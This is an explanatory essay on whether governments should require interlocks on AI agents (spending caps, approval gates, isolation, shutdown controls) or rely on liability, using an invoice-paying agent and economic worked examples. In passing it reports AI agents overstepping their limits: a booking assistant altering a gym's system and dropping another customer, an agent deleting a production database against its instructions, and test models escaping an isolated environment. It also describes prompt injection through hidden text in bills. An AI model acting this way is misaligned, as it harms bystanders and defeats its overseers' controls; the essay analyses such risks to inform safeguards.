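# Interlocks or liability: two ways to make developers limit what AI agents can do

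## What an interlock is, what liability is, and who builds an agent

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions through software tools, whereas a plain chatbot only produces text. For example, an agent that pays a firm's invoices reads the bills that suppliers e-mail, compares each one with the firm's purchase orders, and instructs the bank to pay. The analyst company Forrester reports in *Top Agentic AI Use Cases For AP Automation In 2026* that AI now carries out certain accounts payable tasks from end to end with little human involvement. Such an agent saves clerks time when it pays genuine bills, but if it pays a forged one, the firm's money goes to a thief.

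Governments have two main ways to make companies guard against harm from AI agents. They can require technical limits on what an agent can do, which engineers call interlocks. Or they can make companies pay for the harm and let them choose the limits themselves. People disagree about which approach leads to safer design before harm occurs, and part of the disagreement is about how agents work and who builds them.

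### The companies behind one payment

The core of the invoice agent is a large language model, which cannot move money by itself. After processing a bill, the model writes a request to pay a certain supplier a certain amount. An ordinary program around the model passes the request to the bank's software. The bank's reply goes back to the model, which writes its next request, and so on until no bills are left.

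Each piece of software that the model can call on in this way is a tool. Permissions determine what the agent can do with a tool. For instance, it may be able to read the list of suppliers but not change it. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), uses "action-space" for the range of actions that tools and permissions allow. It distinguishes this from autonomy, the agent's freedom to choose its own steps towards a goal. An invoice agent might have a lot of autonomy but a small action-space if it can work through the bills in any order and by any method but can pay only forty known suppliers.

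Several companies are involved in each payment. A model developer trains the language model. An agent developer builds the program around it and picks the tools. The deployer is the firm that puts the agent into use, and the user is the clerk who gives it instructions. IMDA also counts tool suppliers, here the bank, in the first version of its framework (January 2026). Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, describe a similar division in the European Union's AI Act, which places separate duties on model providers, system providers and deployers.

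No company in this chain sees all of it. Model developers usually have the most technical expertise, as Gardhouse and colleagues point out, but they cannot fully anticipate risks that appear only once someone connects the model to particular tools in a particular setting. Deployers know the setting but know much less about the model.

The split is common. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025. Almost all relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. Thirteen were business platforms, which typically let customers assemble their own agents. On one of these, HubSpot's Breeze, OpenAI supplies the model, HubSpot supplies the templates, and the customer decides whether an action needs approval. OpenAI, by contrast, both trains the model behind ChatGPT Agent and builds the agent itself. A law aimed at "the developer"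 would reach one company for ChatGPT Agent and at least two for Breeze, where the customer also controls one of the most important safeguards.

### What counts as an interlock

An interlock is a control outside the model that makes an action impossible unless a stated condition holds. A household example is the microwave oven, which will not run with its door open. US law requires interlocks on every microwave oven, and the FDA explains in *Microwave Ovens* that they stop the microwaves the moment someone releases the latch or opens the door. The mechanism depends on one easily checked fact, whether the door is latched shut, and does not detect a hand inside the oven or judge whether the cook is careless. The eCFR's *Performance Standards for Microwave and Radio Frequency Emitting Products* defines a safety interlock by its purpose, which is to prevent microwaves "when access to the cavity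 is possible".

In the invoice agent, the place for an interlock is the gap between the model's request and the bank's execution of it. Whatever the model writes, money moves only if the surrounding program and the bank let the request through. Interlocks for agents take six main forms:

- Permission limits restrict the tools and data within the agent's reach. The invoice agent's bank login might work for suppliers on an approved list and give no means of adding a name to that list.
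- With a spending cap, the bank rejects any payment above, say, $5,000, and every payment once the day's total reaches $20,000. The daily total matters because an agent could otherwise send a large sum in small pieces.
- An approval gate holds an action until a person agrees to it. IMDA gives the example of an agent that needs approval only for critical steps, such as payments above a set amount.
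- Network isolation cuts the agent's computer off from everything except the addresses it needs. If it can reach only the mail server and the bank, it cannot upload the firm's accounts to a stranger's website.
- Separate test and live systems let engineers try a new version against a dummy bank. The test copy holds no login for the real bank, so a mistake in it cannot move money.
- A shutdown control lets someone revoke the agent's login, after which every payment fails. The condition here is that nobody has thrown the switch, which means that this interlock does nothing until somebody notices a problem.

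Companies already sell some interlocks. In *Agentic Payments*, the payments company Payabli advertises payment agents that have a fixed list of payees and limits they cannot lift.

Documented controls vary across the market. Staufer and colleagues found documentation of some form of isolated environment for nine of the 30 agents, and of a way to pause or stop the agent for 20. Four agents that act without supervision had no documented way to stop them, and on some business platforms the only choice was to stop every agent at once. Companies with similar products also made quite different choices about the same precaution. ChatGPT Agent needed the user's approval for sensitive steps such as a checkout, whereas Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, went ahead without such approval once a user had started it. These findings come from public documents, not tests, so some agents may have controls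 that their developers never described.

Some agents are also harder to restrict than others. IMDA observes that an agent working through an ordinary web browser can take any action that a person could take with a computer and a browser. Giving such an agent only a few tools therefore limits it very little, and the useful interlock has to be in the system that receives the agent's clicks.

In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) drew attention to a news report about an AI assistant in Australia that booked gym classes for its user. The assistant made unapproved changes in the gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. Booking software that rejected any change to another customer's place would have prevented this. But the gym's software supplier would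 have had to build that limit, and that supplier may have had no dealings with the assistant's developer.

### Refusals and monitoring

Two other safeguards resemble interlocks, but neither makes an action impossible. One is the trained refusal, in which developers train a model to decline harmful requests. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) explains that this training makes some responses more probable and others less so. The model may become very unlikely to request a fraudulent payment, but it still can. A forger can try to make the request more likely again by hiding instructions in the text of a bill, a technique that security researchers call prompt injection.

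A written instruction has the same weakness. If the agent developer adds a line telling the model never to pay more than $5,000, the model will usually comply, but nothing stops the payment when it does not. Instructions also leave much unstated. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, considers a user who tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail platform from a $100,000 investment. The user has not said which methods are off limits or when the agent should ask first, and could hardly list every case.

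The other is monitoring: recording what an agent does and alerting someone when something looks wrong. A monitor may detect the payment to the forger within seconds, but the money may already have left. IMDA therefore lists logging and monitoring separately from controls such as access limits and human approvals. In May 2026 ASD and its partner agencies abroad advised organisations to use both.

A monitor becomes an interlock when no payment can go out until the monitor clears it. If the monitor relies on a second AI model, though, the interlock depends on a judgment that may be wrong, unlike an oven interlock, which depends on whether the door is closed.

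Refusals and monitoring can still catch problems that simple interlocks cannot. A $5,000 spending cap would not stop an agent from paying a forged $900 bill from an approved supplier, but a well-trained model may notice that the firm never ordered the goods.

### Three kinds of liability

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm. A firm that hires a person to pay its bills can hold that person accountable. Riedl and Desai give the example of a human agent who is authorized to spend $100 but spends $150, and so may owe the $50 difference. Software has no money and penalties don't deter it, so either one of the companies in the chain pays or whoever suffered the loss bears it. Suppose the invoice agent receives an e-mail, apparently from a regular supplier, with new bank details and a bill for $40,000. It updates the details and pays, and the money disappears. Whether the agent developer must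 cover the loss depends partly on which kind of liability applies.

Under negligence, a company is liable only if it failed to take reasonable care and that failure caused the harm. The firm would argue that a careful developer would not have let an e-mail alone change a supplier's bank details, and that an approval gate on such changes would have stopped the fraud. The developer might answer that it had supplied a gate and the firm had switched it off. A court would decide what reasonable care required, commonly by weighing the burden of a precaution against the harm it would have prevented. If the developer did take reasonable care and the forgery still got through, the developer owes nothing and the firm bears the loss.

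Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was. Courts have traditionally applied this rule to activities such as blasting with explosives, which remain seriously dangerous even when done properly. The firm would still have to prove that the agent caused its loss, and the firm's own carelessness might reduce the damages. But it would not have to identify a precaution the developer should have taken, and the developer could not avoid liability by showing that it had approval gates.

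A design defect is a flaw in a product's design that makes its maker liable. An oven model with no door interlock has a design defect, whereas a single oven that leaves the factory with a broken latch has a manufacturing defect. Copies of a program are normally identical, so a dangerous flaw in an agent will usually be one of design. Many US courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger, while the European test is whether the product is as safe as people are entitled to expect. For the invoice agent, the obvious alternative is the same product with a gate on changes to bank details, so the missing interlock would be the firm's main evidence. However, product liability law mainly covers injury and damaged property. A firm that has lost only money, as in this example, would often have to rely on its contract with the developer instead.

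### A precaution and an incentive

Comparing interlocks directly with liability is misleading because they are different kinds of thing. An interlock is a precaution, which lowers the chance or size of harm at some cost. Liability is an incentive to take precautions, and a company may choose an interlock as one of them. An agent developer that expects to pay for losses from forged bills might add an approval gate even if no law requires one. It might also pay for a better model, refuse to sell to firms with poor controls, or decide that paying occasional claims is cheaper than any of these precautions.

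Governments can therefore choose between two kinds of law. A safety rule sets a requirement that applies before any harm occurs, such as a duty to put an approval gate on changes to bank details. Liability makes the developer pay for harm after it occurs. Both put financial pressure on the developer, since breaking a rule usually brings a fine. Under a safety rule, a public authority chooses the precaution, and a developer that omits the gate is in breach even if no forged bill ever arrives. Under liability, the developer chooses the precaution, and omitting the gate costs it nothing unless a loss occurs and someone brings a successful claim.

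A law requiring interlocks can fail because the authority chooses the wrong interlock, or one that deployers soon switch off. Under a liability law, the deployer may bear the loss, or a stranger such as the gym customer who lost a place in the queue, rather than the company that could have changed the design.

Supporters of safety rules want governments to require interlocks for dangerous actions before an agent reaches users, because compensation comes after the damage and may never reach the people harmed. Supporters of liability want developers to pay for the harm their agents cause and to choose their own precautions, because developers know their products better than any regulator does. Others want both, with rules setting a minimum for the actions that could do the most damage and liability giving developers a reason to go further.

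## How much precaution is worth taking, with a worked example

Each time an approval gate holds up a payment, a clerk has to stop and review it. A law that led developers to add every possible interlock would prevent some thefts but waste a lot of clerks' time. Comparing safety rules with liability therefore requires some measure of how much precaution is enough. Economists who study law usually define the best level of precaution as the one that minimizes the combined cost of the precautions and the harm that still happens. That level usually leaves some harm unprevented.

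### The Hand formula

The best-known version of this idea comes from a court case about a barge, the *Anna C*. In January 1944 it broke loose from a Manhattan pier with a cargo of flour, shortly after men from a tug had adjusted its mooring lines. It drifted into a tanker, whose propeller broke a hole in its hull. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but its attendant had left the previous afternoon and nobody was aboard to notice the leak. The barge sank, and the courts had to decide whether its owner was partly to blame.

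In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), the US judge Learned Hand wrote that a barge owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the size of the injury if it did (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who leaves out a precaution is negligent if B is less than P times L. P times L is the expected loss, which is the average loss per occasion over many occasions. If a barge has a 1% chance of doing $10,000 of damage on a given day, the expected loss is $100, and a watchman who costs $50 for the day and would prevent the damage is worth hiring.

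Hand applied the formula without figures. He relied on the circumstances of a crowded wartime harbour, where tugs were constantly moving barges about during the short January days. He accepted that an attendant must be able to go ashore at times, and ruled only that the owner should have had one aboard during daylight working hours. The owner therefore had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

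### Testing each added precaution

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, sets out a general model in *Liability for Accidents* (2005). A company spends x on care. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, and an accident does harm H. The best level of care minimises x + p(x)H, the spending on care plus the expected loss. Another euro of care is worth spending as long as it lowers the expected loss by more than a euro. At the best level, the last euro spent lowers it by exactly one euro, so p′(x)H = −1.

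The Hand formula identifies the level of care with the lowest total cost only if a court applies it to each added precaution. Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, gives an example in which an accident does harm of 100. With no care, its probability is 15%. Moderate care costs 3 and lowers the probability to 10%, while high care costs 6 and lowers it to 8%. Moderate care is best, because the cost of care plus expected harm is 13, compared with 15 for no care and 14 for high care. A court that compared high care only with no care would find it worthwhile, since it costs 6 and reduces expected harm by 7. But going from moderate to high care costs 3 more and reduces expected harm by only 2.

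The value of a precaution also depends on what other people are already doing. Feldman and Kim (2005), in *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered*, consider a 10% chance of a $1,000 loss, which the injurer could remove for $60 and the victim could halve for $40. If neither acts, both are negligent. But if the victim has already spent the $40, the expected loss falls to $50, and the injurer is no longer negligent for omitting a $60 precaution. Together they then bear $90, although the injurer could have removed the risk for $60. Feldman and Kim argue that Hand applied the test in this way, taking the other side's actual behaviour as given, and that it can therefore lead to wasteful results. AI agents could raise the same problem. If deployers check changed bank details by hand, a developer can argue that a built-in gate would add little, even if the gate would cost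 less than all the checking.

In the basic model, where only the injurer can prevent accidents, both strict liability and negligence lead to the best level of care. Under strict liability, the company pays for its care and for all the harm, so it has an incentive to minimise the total, x + p(x)H. Under negligence, if the court sets the required care at the best level, a company that meets the standard pays only for its care, while one that falls short also pays for the harm and ends up worse off.

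Under strict liability a court has to measure only the harm, but under negligence it also has to work out what care was best and what care the company took. Some care is hard to observe, such as how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror, an example Shavell gives. Companies have little reason under negligence to improve anything that courts leave out of the standard. Shavell's later survey, *liability for accidents* (2008), includes research and development among the things that courts may find hard to judge. This matters for upstream design, the choices a developer makes before a product reaches users. A court can see whether an agent had an approval gate, but would struggle to say how much the developer should have spent on inventing a better one.

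### The invoice agent in numbers

The same test works for an agent that pays a firm's bills. All the figures here are invented. Suppose one payment in 10,000 goes to a thief and the firm loses 5,000 euros each time. The expected loss is then 0.50 euros per payment. An approval gate costs 0.20 euros per payment and cuts the expected loss to 0.10. Adding a second control, such as a one-day delay before money goes to a new bank account, costs another 0.15 and cuts the expected loss to 0.04.

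| Precautions | Cost of precautions | Expected loss | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Approval gate | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Gate and second control | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.39 |

The gate is worth having because it costs 0.20 and saves 0.40. The second control costs 0.15 but saves only 0.06. A regulator who tested the two only as a package would miss that the second control costs more than it saves, since together they cost 0.35 and save 0.46.

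Suppose each bad payment loses 500 euros instead of 5,000, and the controls cost the same and stop the same proportion of losses. The expected loss without any controls is only 0.05 euros per payment. The gate would cost 0.20 and save 0.04, lowering the expected loss to 0.01. The total cost is 0.05 with no controls, 0.21 with the gate and about 0.35 with both, so the best choice is to use neither and accept the occasional theft.

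On these assumptions, the gate is worthwhile when a bad payment would lose more than 2,500 euros, and the second control is worthwhile when it would lose more than 12,500 euros. A gate that applied only above 2,500 euros would therefore do better than one that applied to every payment. The right threshold varies between firms, and would be 7,500 euros at a firm where thieves succeed with only one payment in 30,000.

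These totals count a euro lost to a thief the same as a euro spent on clerks, whoever bears it. Shavell mostly leaves fairness and the distribution of losses out of the models, partly because governments can redistribute money through taxes. Someone who thinks a developer owes more to the people its product harms than to its own shareholders would accept a higher total cost to prevent more thefts.

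### When only part of the loss reaches the developer

The table includes everybody's costs, but a developer choosing a design considers its own. Let s be the share of the losses that the developer pays for. It may be well below 100%, because some victims never sue, some cannot prove their case, and some have lost only money (a pure economic loss), for which the law often gives no claim against the developer. Its actual size is a separate, factual question. Assume that the developer bears the cost of the gate, for example because customers pay less for a slower agent.

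Under strict liability, a developer without a gate expects to pay 0.50s per payment. With a gate it pays 0.20 for the gate and 0.10s for the remaining losses. The gate saves it money only if 0.40s is more than 0.20, so s must exceed 50%.

Suppose courts applying a negligence rule regard the gate as reasonable care. A developer without one again expects to pay 0.50s, but a developer with one pays 0.20 and owes nothing for the remaining losses. A developer will therefore fit the gate if s exceeds 40%.

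| Share of losses reaching the developer | Its cost without a gate | Its cost with a gate, strict liability | Its cost with a gate, negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 45% | 0.225 | 0.245 | 0.20 |
| 30% | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.20 |

At 45%, the developer adds the gate under negligence but not under strict liability, even though strict liability sounds tougher. This is because adding the gate frees the developer from all liability under negligence, but only makes claims rarer under strict liability.

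The design changes only when s crosses a threshold. Raising s from 10% to 35% would cost the developer more money and give victims more compensation, but the agent would still have no gate. Under strict liability, raising s from 48% to 52% would lead the developer to add one. A reform that fully compensates more victims may therefore have no effect on design.

A safety rule that requires both controls has a total cost of 0.39 whatever the value of s, provided developers obey it. When liability is weak and only 30% of losses reach the developer, the developer installs no gate and the total is 0.50, so the rule is better by 0.11. When liability is stronger and 80% of losses reach the developer, the developer installs the gate alone and the total is 0.30, so the rule is worse by 0.09. A rule requiring only the gate would also give a total of 0.30, but the regulator would have to know that the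 gate was worth its cost and the second control was not.

Courts can make the same mistake as regulators, with milder effects. Suppose a court wrongly decides that reasonable care requires both controls, and the developer must pay for all losses if it is found negligent. Fitting both controls would cost the developer 0.35 per payment. Fitting only the gate and paying for the remaining losses would cost 0.30, so the developer would choose the gate alone, which is the best design. A safety rule with large enough fines would force it to fit both.

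### Developers that cannot pay

A company is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full damages it might owe. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. That person can lose only $30,000, and so treats the $100,000 accident like one that costs $30,000. As a result, the person takes too little care and may also take up an activity that is not worth its risks. An electricity company with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because it can lose only the $100 million.

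Shavell shows that under strict liability, companies with very few assets take no care, and that care then rises with assets. Under negligence, companies start to take full care while their assets are still smaller than the harm they might cause. As with the 40% and 50% thresholds, this is because a company that meets the standard of care escapes liability entirely.

A single loss of 5,000 euros would bankrupt few developers. But copies of an agent share the same flaws, so a forged bill that fools one may fool them all. If a developer with 2 million euros in assets sold the agent to 1,000 firms and each lost 5,000 euros in the same week, the developer would owe 5 million euros and could pay only 40% of it.

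Insurance partly solves this problem, because a fully insured developer would pay premiums that reflect the whole expected loss. However, companies with few assets have little reason to buy it. If the person with $30,000 bought a $100,000 policy, seven-tenths of the premium would cover losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. Governments can make insurance compulsory or require companies to hold a minimum amount of assets. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) points out that such requirements may keep out some small companies whose activities are worthwhile.

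Insurance also improves care only if the insurer can see how much care a company takes and charge less for a safer product. Otherwise, insurance gives the company less reason to be careful. According to Shavell, insurers can check whether a safety device is installed more easily than they can check how people behave. By that reasoning, an insurer could fairly easily check whether an agent has an approval gate, but would find it harder to check whether clerks read what they approve.

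### How much people use the agent

Harm depends on how often people do something as well as how carefully they do it. An agent that makes twice as many payments will send about twice as much money to thieves, even with a good gate. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell 1980) shows that negligence does not address how often people act. A driver who takes reasonable care owes nothing to the pedestrians hit despite that care, so the driver has no reason to count the risk to them when deciding whether to drive. Under strict liability, the driver would pay for those accidents and would make only the trips that were worth it. Taxi companies would raise fares to cover the accidents, and people would take fewer taxis.

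With the gate in place, each payment the agent makes costs 0.30 euros, of which 0.20 is for the gate and 0.10 is expected losses. Suppose that there are no other costs, that the losses fall on strangers, and that having the agent make a certain kind of payment is worth 0.25 to the firm using it. Under negligence, the developer can charge 0.20, so the firm will use the agent. Under strict liability, the developer has to charge 0.30, so the firm will not. It is better for the agent not to make these payments, because they cost more than they are worth.

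When the victim is the customer, the result depends on whether customers know the risk. A firm that knows it will lose 0.10 per payment on average counts this as part of the price and makes the right decision without strict liability. A firm that underestimates the risk will use the agent too much under negligence, but not under strict liability, because the price then already includes the risk.

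Liability would be unnecessary if customers could judge the risk of each product. They would see that an agent without a gate costs them 0.50 per payment and one with a gate 0.30, and developers would add gates to win their business. But if customers know only the average risk of all agents, a developer cannot charge more for a gate they cannot see. Shavell makes this point about restaurants, which would have little reason to keep a cleaner kitchen if diners knew only how common food poisoning was in general. The 2025 AI Agent Index found gaps in developers' documentation, so buyers of agents may often be in the same position as those diners.

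Under strict liability, customers who receive full compensation have less reason to be careful. Courts can reduce or refuse damages to careless victims, but that does not affect how much customers use a product. In Shavell's example, a man with a power mower has no reason to mow less often if the manufacturer pays for every accident that happens despite his care. A deployer that pays a flat monthly fee for an agent is in a similar position, whereas one that pays a fee for each payment the agent makes would still face the cost of the risk. No liability rule based on care and harm alone can get both the injurer's and the victim's decisions right, because that would require each of them to bear the whole loss.

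### Four factors in choosing between rules and liability

Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983; journal version 1984) compares liability and regulation on four factors: who knows about the risks, whether injurers can pay, whether they may escape a lawsuit, and what each approach costs to run.

Liability has the advantage when companies understand their risks better than a public authority does, and a rule is better when the authority knows more. A developer that knows the figures in the example will choose the gate alone. A regulator who wrongly believed that one payment in 1,000 went to a thief would require both controls, because the second would then appear to save 0.60 for 0.15. It also matters whether victims notice the harm themselves. Shavell regards liability as more suitable where they do and regulation as more suitable where they do not. A firm usually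 notices missing money and can bring a claim, but some harms come to light only if the state looks for them.

A company's inability to pay for the harm it causes is a reason to prefer safety rules over liability, because a regulator can require a precaution whatever the company's assets. The National Academies' *Product Liability and Innovation* (1994) also gives this as a reason to regulate.

The chance that an injurer will escape a lawsuit is another reason to prefer rules, though higher damages can sometimes offset it. Shavell explains that if an injurer has to pay in only a fraction q of cases, a court can restore the incentive to take care by multiplying the damages by 1/q. With q at 40%, damages for a 5,000-euro loss would be 12,500 euros. This does not work if the company has no money. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, therefore separate injurers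 who escape suit from injurers who cannot pay, two problems that earlier writers had often treated as one.

Higher damages may also make small claims worth bringing. In Shavell's example, an injurer is certain to cause a loss of 100 but can cut the chance to 1% by spending 1. If suing costs the victim 200, no victim sues, so the injurer does nothing and the loss always occurs. If victims did sue, the injurer would take the precaution, and the total cost, including the rare lawsuit, would be about 4. Small thefts through an agent could go unprevented for the same reason, even where a very cheap check would stop them.

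Liability generally costs less to administer than regulation. Courts deal only with cases in which harm has occurred, while a regulator has to write rules and inspect companies that may never harm anyone. For this reason, the National Academies consider liability better suited to very unlikely events. But Shavell cites estimates that legal and other costs of lawsuits come to a dollar or more for every dollar that victims receive.

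That could change the result of the invoice example. Under strict liability with damages paid in full, the developer fits the gate and pays damages of 0.10 per payment. Another 0.10 in legal costs would raise the total from 0.30 to 0.40, slightly more than the rule requiring both controls, which costs 0.39 excluding enforcement. Negligence would avoid most of the legal costs if everyone agreed that the gate was reasonable care, since victims would then have little reason to sue. If people disagreed, each case would cost more, because the court would have to decide what care was reasonable.

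Shavell concludes that governments had been broadly sensible to leave ordinary accidents mainly to liability and to regulate serious hazards to health and the environment more heavily. A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, finds that using both is generally better than using either alone.

Later work also takes into account that courts make mistakes. In *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013) argue that unpredictable judgments discourage companies from entering a market or developing new products, even useful ones. A safety standard set in advance can reduce that uncertainty. They argue that a company that meets the standard should sometimes be free of liability altogether and sometimes only pay less.

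## The case for requiring interlocks by rule

The first argument for safety rules is that payment cannot undo some kinds of harm. Damages for a death can compensate only the relatives. A clinic can compensate patients whose records an agent has posted online, but it cannot make the records private again. Nor can damages restore deleted data. *AI is already too powerful* (2026), by the US congressman Ted Lieu, recounts how an agent deleted a software company's entire production database, the live data its product ran on, in April 2026.

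A rule also covers the first agent a developer sells. Liability can influence that agent's design too, but only if the developer foresees the accident and expects to pay for it. A new kind of product has no record of claims for the developer to learn from or for its insurer to use in setting a premium. Lieu compares AI models with factories, subways and power grids, which have emergency stops, and with the food, toys and cars that US agencies can take off the market. Recalls are the weaker comparison because they happen after a dangerous product has reached the public.

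The remaining argument is that a rule stops developers from gaining a competitive advantage by leaving out the gate. In the invoice example, if the developer bears only 30% of losses under strict liability, the approval gate raises its expected cost from 0.15 to 0.23 euros per payment. On 10 million payments a year, a careful developer is 800,000 euros worse off than a rival without the gate. It can charge more only if customers can see what they are getting, and often they cannot. A rule that makes both developers fit the gate removes the rival's advantage. This argument depends on liability being weak, because if developers bore all losses, the company without the gate would be at a disadvantage.

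### Design first, then guards, then warnings

Under the standard order of measures in product safety law, a manufacturer should first remove a hazard by changing the design, then add a guard if some danger remains, and rely on warnings only for what the guard cannot prevent. Design changes come first because they protect users even when they fail to read, remember or act on a warning.

Removing the hazard could mean giving the invoice agent no bank login. The agent would prepare the payments and a clerk would send them. If customers want the agent to pay bills itself, the next best measure is a guard, such as a list of approved accounts that the agent cannot change. The weakest measure is a line in the manual advising firms to check new bank details by telephone.

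The EU's Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, makes this order compulsory. Manufacturers must eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as possible, then protect people against the risks that remain, and then inform users of any that are left. They may not choose a warning instead of a guard just because it is cheaper. The regulation applies from 20 January 2027 (corrected from 14 January in the published text) and replaces a 2006 directive that already contained the same order.

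The regulation also requires an interlocking guard to prevent the machine's dangerous functions from starting until the guard is closed, and to trigger a stop command when it opens. If a worker could reach a blade before it stops spinning, the guard must also stay locked until the danger has passed. If part of the guard is missing or broken, the machine must stop or be unable to start. The equivalent for an agent would be an approval gate that blocks every payment when the approval software crashes.

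These requirements also cover software. A safety component may be purely digital, and manufacturers must protect safety-critical software against accidental and deliberate corruption. If a machine's behaviour changes through learning, its control system must not let it act outside its defined task and movement space. An outside body must assess machine-learning components that perform a safety function. These rules come close to a legal limit on an agent's action-space, but they apply only to machinery, which by definition has moving parts. They therefore cover a warehouse robot but not an invoice agent. The EU AI Act covers software agents, but its approach is more general.

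The US standard for microwave ovens, 21 CFR 1030.10, is narrower and more exact. It has applied to ovens made since October 1971. At five centimetres from the surface, no more than 1 milliwatt of microwave radiation per square centimetre may escape before sale, and no more than 5 afterwards. The standard then sets conditions for the interlocks:

- Every oven needs at least two working safety interlocks.
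- At least one must be out of reach of any part of the body and of any straight object 10 centimetres long, so that nobody can trip it with a finger or a pencil.
- The failure of any single mechanical or electrical part must not disable all the interlocks.
- The oven must monitor at least one of the required interlocks and, if that interlock fails, stop working until someone repairs it.

Most of this list concerns what happens when an interlock breaks or someone interferes with it. If a law required only "an approval gate" for AI agents, a developer could comply with a gate that the agent could switch off, or one that failed without anyone noticing. The oven standard was also easier to write, because every oven has the same hazard, whereas agents differ in which of their actions are dangerous.

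### The Therac-25

The best-known case of a manufacturer dropping interlocks is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed what happened in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993). The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had worked on two earlier machines, the Therac-6 and Therac-20, which had hardware interlocks. AECL left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software to check that the machine was safe to fire. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machine gave six patients massive overdoses, and at least three of them died as a result.

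The Therac-25 could treat patients with either electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired a far stronger electron beam at a metal target, and a filter spread the resulting rays over the treatment area. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path for each treatment. The main danger was that the machine would fire the strong beam without the target and filter in place.

This happened at a hospital in Tyler, Texas, in March 1986. The operator typed "x" for X-rays, noticed the mistake and quickly changed it to "e" for electrons. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and because of a programming error, the software could miss a change made during that time. One part of the program set the turntable for electrons while another left the beam set for X-rays. The screen showed the correct treatment. The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54", which the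 operator's manual did not explain, and the operator pressed a key to continue. The patient should have received 180 rads (a unit of radiation dose). According to later estimates, he received between 16,500 and 25,000 rads, and he died five months later.

The Therac-20's software contained the same error that had caused the overdoses in Texas. A physicist at the University of Chicago discovered this after students there kept blowing a Therac-20's fuses by entering unusual instructions. The machine's independent protective circuits had prevented the beam from firing, so nobody was hurt.

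Correcting that error did not make the Therac-25 safe. In January 1987, at a hospital in Yakima, Washington, a different error led to another fatal overdose. The software used a counter to decide whether to check the equipment's position, and skipped the check whenever the counter returned to zero, which happened on every 256th pass. AECL's eventual repairs included a hardware circuit that could shut off the beam independently of the software.

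Leveson and Turner warn against blaming a single cause. They also criticise AECL's poor testing, its confidence in the software and its slow investigation of early reports. The machine was regulated, but the FDA had let it onto the market as equivalent to earlier models, so a duty to notify an agency before selling a product did not protect the patients. A specific rule requiring an independent circuit to block the strong beam whenever the target was out of place would have prevented the Tyler overdoses.

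A limit on an agent should not depend on the system it limits. An interlock can be software, as nearly every interlock on an invoice agent will be. A spending cap at the bank can serve the same purpose as the Therac-20's circuits because it runs on another company's computers and the model's output cannot alter it. A sentence in the agent's instructions forbidding payments above $5,000 is more like the Therac-25's software checks. The agent that deleted the database also had instructions, and when it was asked to explain, its reply stated that it had violated every principle it was given. A login without permission to delete the database would have prevented the deletion.

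A control can look independent without being so. If the agent's login allows it to edit the list of approved suppliers, the list doesn't restrict it. If a second copy of the same model checks each payment, a forged bill that gets past one copy may get past both. Controls outside the model can also be flawed. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under test had broken out of an isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Lieu argues that this shows the need for another way to shut a model down. It is also a reason for any rule on interlocks to require testing and a backup, as the oven standard does.

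### The kill switch bills

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Lieu and the Republican congressman Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which would give the Department of Homeland Security 90 days to write a rule on shutdown controls. Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off users, suspend particular accounts and shut the whole system down. They would also have to report serious incidents within 15 days.

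The bill covers AI systems whose training used computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It applies to a company that offers such a system to others and, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The company need not have trained the model, because the definition includes companies that operate a system containing such a model. An agent developer that builds on someone else's model could therefore be covered, but few would earn enough.

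After a "covered incident", the department could order a company to restrict or shut down its system. Such incidents would include interference with a shutdown instruction, a loss of control, and unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey the order in the meantime. Fines would reach $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions.

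The Hugging Face breach, which prompted the bill, might not have triggered these emergency powers. Incidents count only if they occur outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began in a test of an unreleased OpenAI model. A lawyer could argue that the breach still counts, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment and the models had left theirs. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could argue that the breach was exempt under that term.

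The bill would probably change the design of agents less than its name suggests. It would not require a spending cap or an approval gate on any agent, and a shutdown control would usually come too late to stop a forged invoice. The affected companies may also already have the required ability. Lieu recalls that in June 2026 a Commerce Department export control directive led to Anthropic's two most powerful models going offline. He objects that the government had to improvise with a trade law that offered nothing between inaction and a complete shutdown. The bill would address this by creating a legal procedure with milder steps.

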